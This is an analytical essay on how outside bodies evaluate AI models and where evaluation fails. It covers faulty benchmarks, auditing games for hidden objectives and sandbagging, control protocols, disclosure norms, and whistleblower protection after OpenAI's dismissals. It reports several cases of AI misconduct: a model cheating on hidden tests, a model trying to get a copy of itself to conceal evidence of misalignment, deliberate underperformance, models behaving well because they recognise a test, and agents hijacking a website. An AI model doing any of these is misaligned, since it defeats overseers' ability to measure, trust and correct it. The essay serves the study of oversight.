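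In the network's joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one, using Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Later rounds covered more languages and tested AI agents. When two institutes get different scores from the same model, the cause is probably a difference in method, such as how they set up the model or graded its answers. Participants have therefore focused on making their methods comparable, and the exercises have done less to challenge any company's safety claims.

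Members of the network have also published a series of posts on good practice. In the post on disclosure, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default. Evaluators should state:

- why they ran the test and what kind of use it represents,
- what they measured, how they scored it and how far people checked any automatic scoring,
- which version of the model they tested, with its settings and instructions,
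- how uncertain the result is and where it may not apply,
- what relationship they have with the developer.

In the post's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better. If each model were tested on a separate random set of questions, telling 83% from 87% by the usual statistical standard would take roughly 600 questions per model. When a company's model scores just below a danger threshold on a short test, the result is therefore very weak evidence that the model is really below the threshold.

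Evaluators should withhold dangerous technical content, methods that would help people defeat safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training models on them. How much they withhold depends on the audience. Developers may need every detail to fix a weakness, trusted bodies such as other institutes can see sensitive material under controls, and the public gets what it needs to judge the result. For example, evaluators should tell OpenAI exactly how the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked, and tell the public how long it took to find and which version it defeated.

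### The governments' own interests

This guidance is voluntary, and the advice to disclose conflicts of interest is awkward for governments. A government may buy AI for its offices and armed forces, promote its national AI industry and compete with other countries while one of its agencies tests the models. Its intelligence services may even prefer exploiting a model's hacking abilities to having them restricted.

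Conflicts of interest are easy to find at government institutes. In February 2025, on the day it renamed its AI institute, the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The duties of CAISI, the American institute, include opposing what it considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. When CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The results may well have been correct, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

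The US government has also clashed openly with a company whose models it tests. Transformer reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model. The Commerce Department had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but changed its mind during hiring. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. A company could reasonably wonder whether politics would affect how such a government presented the test results.

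None of this shows that either institute has altered a finding. AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak even though the British government had signed a partnership with OpenAI the year before. It would offer some protection if institutes from several countries tested the same model, since their governments' interests differ. But a developer can decide which countries take part. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to American organisations and AISI, so an institute in France or Japan that doubted the British results could not have repeated the tests.

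## Testing the tests and the testers

Several institutes that run the same faulty test on the same model will get the same wrong answer. Meta-evaluation means checking the tests or the evaluators who run them. Auditors can check a test question by question, plant a fault in a model to see whether evaluators find it, or recalculate a result under different rules to see how much it changes.

### Faulty questions

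SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well AI models repair software. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

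Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of the original repair that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function by name, so a working repair that used a different name failed.
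- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug, while the tests checked the repairs of three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Models had also seen some of the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI questioned one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite parts of some original repairs or problem descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

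OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. Some task descriptions left out requirements or misled the model. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'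 records of past changes.

Tests can contain errors even in mathematics, which looks easier to score because a computer can compare a model's answer with the right one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

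The true error rate was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flagged errors, Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors, and Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. If the two reviews counted errors in the same way, the human reviewers of 2024 had caught only about one error in eight.

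| Test | Problems examined | Share faulty | Who found the faults | How long people had cited scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59.4% of those examined | OpenAI, which had selected the problems | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 by filter, 286 closely | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) of all tasks | OpenAI | At least 8 months |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | Epoch AI, which had built the test | 19 months |

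OpenAI has an interest in which coding tests people trust, because its own models compete on them. But it published examples of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, with the code, so any programmer can check them. Outsiders had less chance to check FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owns many of the questions, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch could not share them with other parties without OpenAI's written permission. Some secrecy is justified because models learn the answers to public tests, but a few outside mathematicians could have reviewed the problems under a confidentiality agreement.

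AI made the later reviews much cheaper, and it will probably find many more errors in old tests. A new risk is that several models may make the same mistake and flag a correct answer as wrong, and a hurried reviewer may then change it. The revised test would reward the models' mistake. Epoch was right to have people check the flags before it changed anything.

### What faulty questions do to a score

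The effect depends on how often a model gets credit for the faulty questions. Let *b* be the share of questions that are faulty, *p* the model's success rate on the sound ones and *g* the rate at which it gets credit on the faulty ones:

score = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *g*

If the faulty questions reject every correct answer, *g* is zero and no model can score above 1 − *b*. Suppose a company treats a score of 60% or more as dangerous, and 35% of the questions are faulty in this way. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions scores 58.5%, and the company declares it safe. If the model instead gets credit for half the faulty questions, perhaps because it remembers answers the tests accept, it scores 76%.

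Both effects were present in SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which leaves at most 418 sound ones. A model that scores 80% has passed 400 problems. If it failed all the faulty ones, it solved 96% of the sound ones, but if it passed 31 of the faulty ones from memory, it solved only 88%. Nobody can tell from the score which of these happened. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems, so there may be more faulty ones.

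The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, was higher than the share of sound tasks. That score means passing about 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 sound tasks and the engineers' review only 482. So the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. Incomplete tests, which let partial repairs through, were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The model presumably passed other broken tasks by remembering, copying or guessing what the hidden tests required.

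Errors in FrontierMath mostly made models look less capable than they were. Before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the three easier tiers. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If none of the 128 could be answered correctly before the correction, the highest possible score was 57%, about seven points above the record.

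Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's blog post, gives GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier as about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after. Faulty problems made up 38% of that tier. If GPT-5.5 had got no credit for any of them, and then did as well on the corrected problems as on the sound ones, its score would have risen to only about 57%. Different test settings may explain some of the remaining gap. The blog post also reports Epoch's finding that the models' ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore mattered little to a customer choosing between two models, but they would have badly misled anyone who used the score to judge how close a model was to a given level of ability.

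### Planted faults

Even with a sound test, an evaluator can miss things. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden fault in a model and another tries to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can tell whether the second team found it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden aim of earning high scores from reward models, which automatically grade answers during training. The model had learned to expect these graders to favor certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it produced them even where nobody had trained it to. Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained.

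Three teams found the hidden aim. They had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Between them they examined the model's internal workings, provoked it with unusual prompts and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model queries, and it failed. This supports the case for giving evaluators deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the fourth team needed the weights, the data or both. With only four attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

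Anthropic later had an AI agent investigate the same model on its own. The agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined findings from many investigations. One failed search by such an agent is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

The investigators did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Another team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests, under certain conditions. The investigators could not reliably tell these from the others. Judging the models by their answers did not work. Measurements of the models' internal states were more promising but could also mislead.

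One technique, further training on a single correct example of the task, consistently brought sandbagging models up to their full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The researchers still recommended that developers use it. An evaluator checking a claim about what a model can do needs the model's full score and does not need to know whether the earlier score was low on purpose.

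False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. In a hypothetical example, one model in 20 sandbags, and a method flags 80% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones. Of 1,000 models, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190, so only about one flag in six is correct. When the method clears a model, the chance that the model is sandbagging still falls from 5% to about 1.3%. A real auditing game has to include honest models to measure the false-alarm rate.

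*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and did not admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that performed well when tested alone did not help the agent. It did best with tools that only query a model from outside. This seems to conflict with the earlier game at Anthropic, where only the team without deeper access failed. But the investigators, models and tools all differed, and an agent may be worse than a human specialist at using evidence about a model's internal workings.

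### Natural faults

Success in these games may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. Organisers usually plant a fault through short, targeted extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that builds up gradually. Natural faults also come without training documents that describe them, so searching the data may be less useful. Investigators in a game have been told to look for something strange, and people can only plant faults they have thought of. *AuditBench* provides direct evidence for part of this worry, because the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into a model. Evaluators therefore cannot quote a single detection rate for natural faults.

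Redwood Research's version of the objection applies to any attempt to prove that a model is well-meaning. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue that it is hard to rule out scheming by a capable model. They want companies to assume that the model is scheming and test whether their safeguards would still prevent a disaster. In such a test, a team of people plays the hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, a company should not rest its safety claim on an evaluator's good record of finding planted faults, because a real schemer might not resemble any of them.

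A defender of auditing games can reply that Redwood's approach also uses a stand-in, since people attack the safeguards in place of the model. If those people are less inventive than the model, the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. An evaluator who misses simple planted faults is unlikely to find subtle natural ones, and a company or regulator should know that before relying on a clean report. So I think auditing games are better for rejecting weak methods than for certifying strong ones.

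Companies could narrow the gap by using faults they have already found in their own models. For example, OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI could give outside evaluators a saved copy of a model with a natural fault like this, along with copies that lack it, and see which they pick out. The game would still leave out faults that OpenAI had missed.

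### Results that depend on a rule

Even when an evaluator notices everything, the result can depend on how it counts what it saw. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

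| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the second interval is so wide.

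METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The outside evaluator therefore had to rely partly on the developer's evidence for the most important question after its own test failed.

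The same problem had occurred with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the test. Scores also depend on how much computing the evaluator pays for. In one of the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A report should describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

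The choice of test format can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, looked at a test of solving virology laboratory problems in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so readers would have seen no improvement. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

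An evaluator can limit the damage by choosing the rule before the test and also publishing the results under the other plausible rules. METR did the second for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its normal method gave a figure of 11.3 hours, but publishing only that figure would have hidden how inconclusive the test was.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. This speculation may not affect their behaviour, and researchers can check by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

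Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research and OpenAI removed o3's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Removing reasoning could have raised the rate by disturbing the model in other ways, but this is less likely because adding reasoning had the opposite effect. Awareness of being tested was clearly not the only reason o3 behaved well, since it also behaved well most of the time without it.

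A model's written reasoning shows only some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while measurements of its internal states suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal states into words, found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had written nothing about being tested. These methods are new and may overestimate or underestimate awareness.

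A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of tempting situations that it thinks are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, it has practically no chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving. If it suspects 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 2% of tests and has a 13% chance of a clean record. If it suspects 99%, the chance is 82%. Running more tests of the same kind helps little at that point, and evaluators would do better to make the tests more realistic or study records of real use.

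Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows the difficulty in practice. According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo let the model know that high scores might lead the company to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered nearly every question correctly, so it apparently did not sandbag. But in 52% of these cases, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the cases without the threat. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

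Apollo concludes that evaluators should always assume that awareness is affecting the results of external tests. It wants them to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal states and any tools the company uses to suppress awareness. Apollo sells no models, but it carries out such evaluations and so would benefit from this access. The o3 experiment still supports Apollo's case, because it required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

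METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is consistent, but it means that improving a model's behaviour will no longer be enough to reassure anyone. The developer would also have to show how the improvement came about, and METR says that nobody can check this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

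### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can spot few of these problems unless the evaluator reports how it ran the test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for this. It asks evaluators to justify their choices and to state their assumptions and the limits of their results. They should also cover six subjects:

- who the evaluators are and what expertise they have,
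- what they tested, and when the result will be out of date,
- how they tested it and what the scores mean,
- what access, time, computing power and money they had,
- who selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest,
- who reviewed the work and how readers can report mistakes.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and by outside evaluators, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (reported fully) on each point. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on selection, payment and conflicts of interest (0.15). None listed what would make its results obsolete. Scores varied even within one company, with four Google documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores measure only disclosure, so a poor evaluation reported in full could score higher than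 a careful one reported tersely.

STREAM is a narrower and more technical checklist, for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, how evaluators graded the answers, the version of the model, the uncertainty of the score and how human experts did on the same test. Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, compared it with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and let the companies dispute the assessment before completing it. The reports came out before STREAM, so any gaps do not show that the companies ignored it.

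Each of 16 criteria was met, in full or in part, by at least one of the three reports. No report met seven others. None gave an example question with its answer, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious for a safety claim, because a company that never names such a result can explain away any result it gets.

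Google also left out human experts' scores. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but gave little idea of how dangerous the model was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. On one test the experts had faced a harder version, so that comparison overstates how well the model did against them. But readers who knew the model was roughly as good as specialists would have read the report very differently.

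Checklists add work for evaluators who are already short of time, and few people fill them in voluntarily. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, therefore built software that collects published results and marks what is missing. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

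## Researchers and employees who raise challenges uninvited

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. A developer that issues all the invitations can steer outsiders away from a problem it wants to hide, and it won't invite anyone to look for a problem it doesn't know about. Researchers and employees who act uninvited can find both kinds of problem. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site and that the company knew for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers did. But a company can close the account of an outside researcher who raises a problem, or fire an employee who does.

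### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

Anyone can prompt a public model, but many safety tests break its terms of service. For example, a researcher has to ask a chatbot how to make a weapon to learn whether it will explain, and the terms usually forbid asking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviews the policies of seven AI companies and reports that researchers working in the public interest had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. It gave no warning or reason, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

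The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone the threat deterred entirely.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour. The company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States it could otherwise use laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking copyright protection. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies in early 2024.
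- A technical safe harbour. The company would not suspend accounts for such research. Trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or suspended researchers could appeal.

Neither promise protects anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out. The technical promise is also harder to keep, because a researcher and a terrorist may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues reply that researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. Reviewing conduct afterwards works for insults and plagiarism, but it is less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a virus, since the harm might come before the review. For such a model, it makes more sense to have a university approve researchers in advance, which still takes the choice of researcher away from the company.

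### How software flaws get reported

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs someone to report it to. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former software security tester, told a 2024 workshop that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, whereas for AI he wrote a paper and posted it online (Freedom to Tinker). According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), the software industry developed its practice, called coordinated disclosure, over three decades.

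| Step | Software | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder writes to the software maker's security contact. | The finder may not know whom to tell, since one model can sit inside many companies' products. |
| Acknowledgement | The maker confirms receipt, usually within days, and tries to reproduce the flaw. | Some companies reply and others don't. The flaw may appear in only some of a model's answers. |
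| Deadline | Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a fix, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University 45. | There is no customary deadline. |
| Publication | The finder publishes after the fix, or when time runs out. | The finder decides alone, unless a contract forbids it. |
| Shared identifier | Everyone uses the same number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. | No numbering system is in general use. |

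The deadline gives the finder some power, because a software maker knows that customers will read about the flaw even if it ignores the report. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review in May 2026. *FLARE-AI* cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up repairs.

Deadlines would need some changes for AI. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by rewriting a few lines, but a company may have to retrain a model or add a filter to stop a jailbreak, and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Publishing the method after 90 days could then help attackers more than users. The finder could instead publish only that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how often it works. Project Zero began something similar in 2025, announcing soon after each report which product had a flaw, without the details.

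*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and others, adapts the software system to AI. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of subjects and protect those who send them, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how Meta might subscribe to all of such a centre's reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity. Another proposal from the 2024 workshop includes an adjudication process, which AI needs more than software does because a company can deny that a model's behaviour is a flaw.

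Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. Several companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic began offering bounties in 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects, and OpenAI began in 2025 for jailbreaks on biological subjects. Both companies initially chose who could take part, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement. Google's 2025 bounty for AI products left out jailbreaks. No major developer appears to have adopted the whole package by late 2026.

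A bounty with a non-disclosure agreement may well make a model safer by helping the company find flaws, but it does little to help outsiders challenge the company's safety claims, because the company can keep those flaws secret.

### Models that anyone can download

Researchers don't need an account to test a model whose weights are public. They can run it on their own computers, retrain it to remove the safeguards and publish whatever they find. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and marks three as having had no company involvement. All three cover models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen.

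But attackers can download the weights as soon as outside researchers can, so a warning comes too late to stop the release. The weights also come without the developer's training records, its incident reports or the models it uses only internally. An outsider could use the weights to measure how well a model hacks, but couldn't learn from them what the developer's agents had done inside the company. The public depends on the developer or its employees for that information.

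### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August, Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets. Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, as OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

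On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

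OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In a public statement, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied firing them for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

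Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Both suspect another motive, and Korbak believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

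Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked a secret. They deny it, and Greenblatt denies having passed confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not said what information they mishandled or who received it. The deleted messages may have contained secrets or nothing of interest, so they can't show whether anyone leaked. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but using them also left him without evidence that might have cleared him.

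OpenAI's motive for the dismissals is also unproved. It was investigating a real leak, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, so it did not use the dismissals to end outside evaluation, which the researchers had feared it would. But it also dismissed three of its most outspoken safety researchers at once and, they say, never gave them a written explanation. An employer that had found serious misconduct could have told them privately what it was. OpenAI may have done so in a form they dispute, but it has not said so publicly.

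The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee who doesn't know which conversation broke the rules has reason to avoid them all. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC (2026)), and Wang feared that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Both have a stake in the dispute, but the fear they describe is plausible.

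### What whistleblower law covers

Korbak and Balesni's conversations with outside researchers were probably not legally protected as whistleblowing. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

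California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, contains new whistleblower protections, whose text FindLaw reproduces. They depend on three things:

- Who reports. The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* thinks this probably includes most safety staff. It excludes contractors and outside evaluators.
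- What they report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's rules for frontier AI or poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- Who hears it. The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

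METR and journalists are not on that list. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, is probably a federal authority, so an employee could be protected for telling CAISI something they could be fired for telling METR.

The list does include superiors, which might help Balesni, who says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If he could show that he had reported a danger covered by the law, and that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. To meet that demanding standard, OpenAI would probably have to reveal much of what its investigation found. But a general argument against one type of model might not count as a report of a specific danger.

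California's law sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. To meet it, an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the actual break-in did far less harm. LawAI notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. It adds that California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though an employee can also sue for damages.

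Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It would also cover contractors and former employees. But it is designed for reports to the authorities and inside the company, so it would not have protected a conversation with METR either. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, alone or as part of the annual defence bill, it will have to be reintroduced.

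### Secrets that matter for safety

A company has good reasons to control who hears about its model designs. A rival that learned how to make a model more powerful by hiding its reasoning might copy the technique. After the report on Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak could therefore cause the harm that Balesni wanted to prevent. An employee acting alone also can't be sure where a secret will end up, since evaluators work with several companies and change jobs; METR has since hired Greenblatt. Even Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR.

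The strongest reply is that a model's design can be dangerous, as when a new architecture hides part of the model's reasoning. A company that keeps such a design secret is withholding evidence against its own safety claim, and its employees may be the only people who can tell evaluators what to ask about.

Legislators can accept this reply and still limit whom employees may tell. American law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Legislators could add a few approved evaluators, bound to secrecy, to the list of permitted recipients, and extend the protection to reports of serious dangers that involve no violation.

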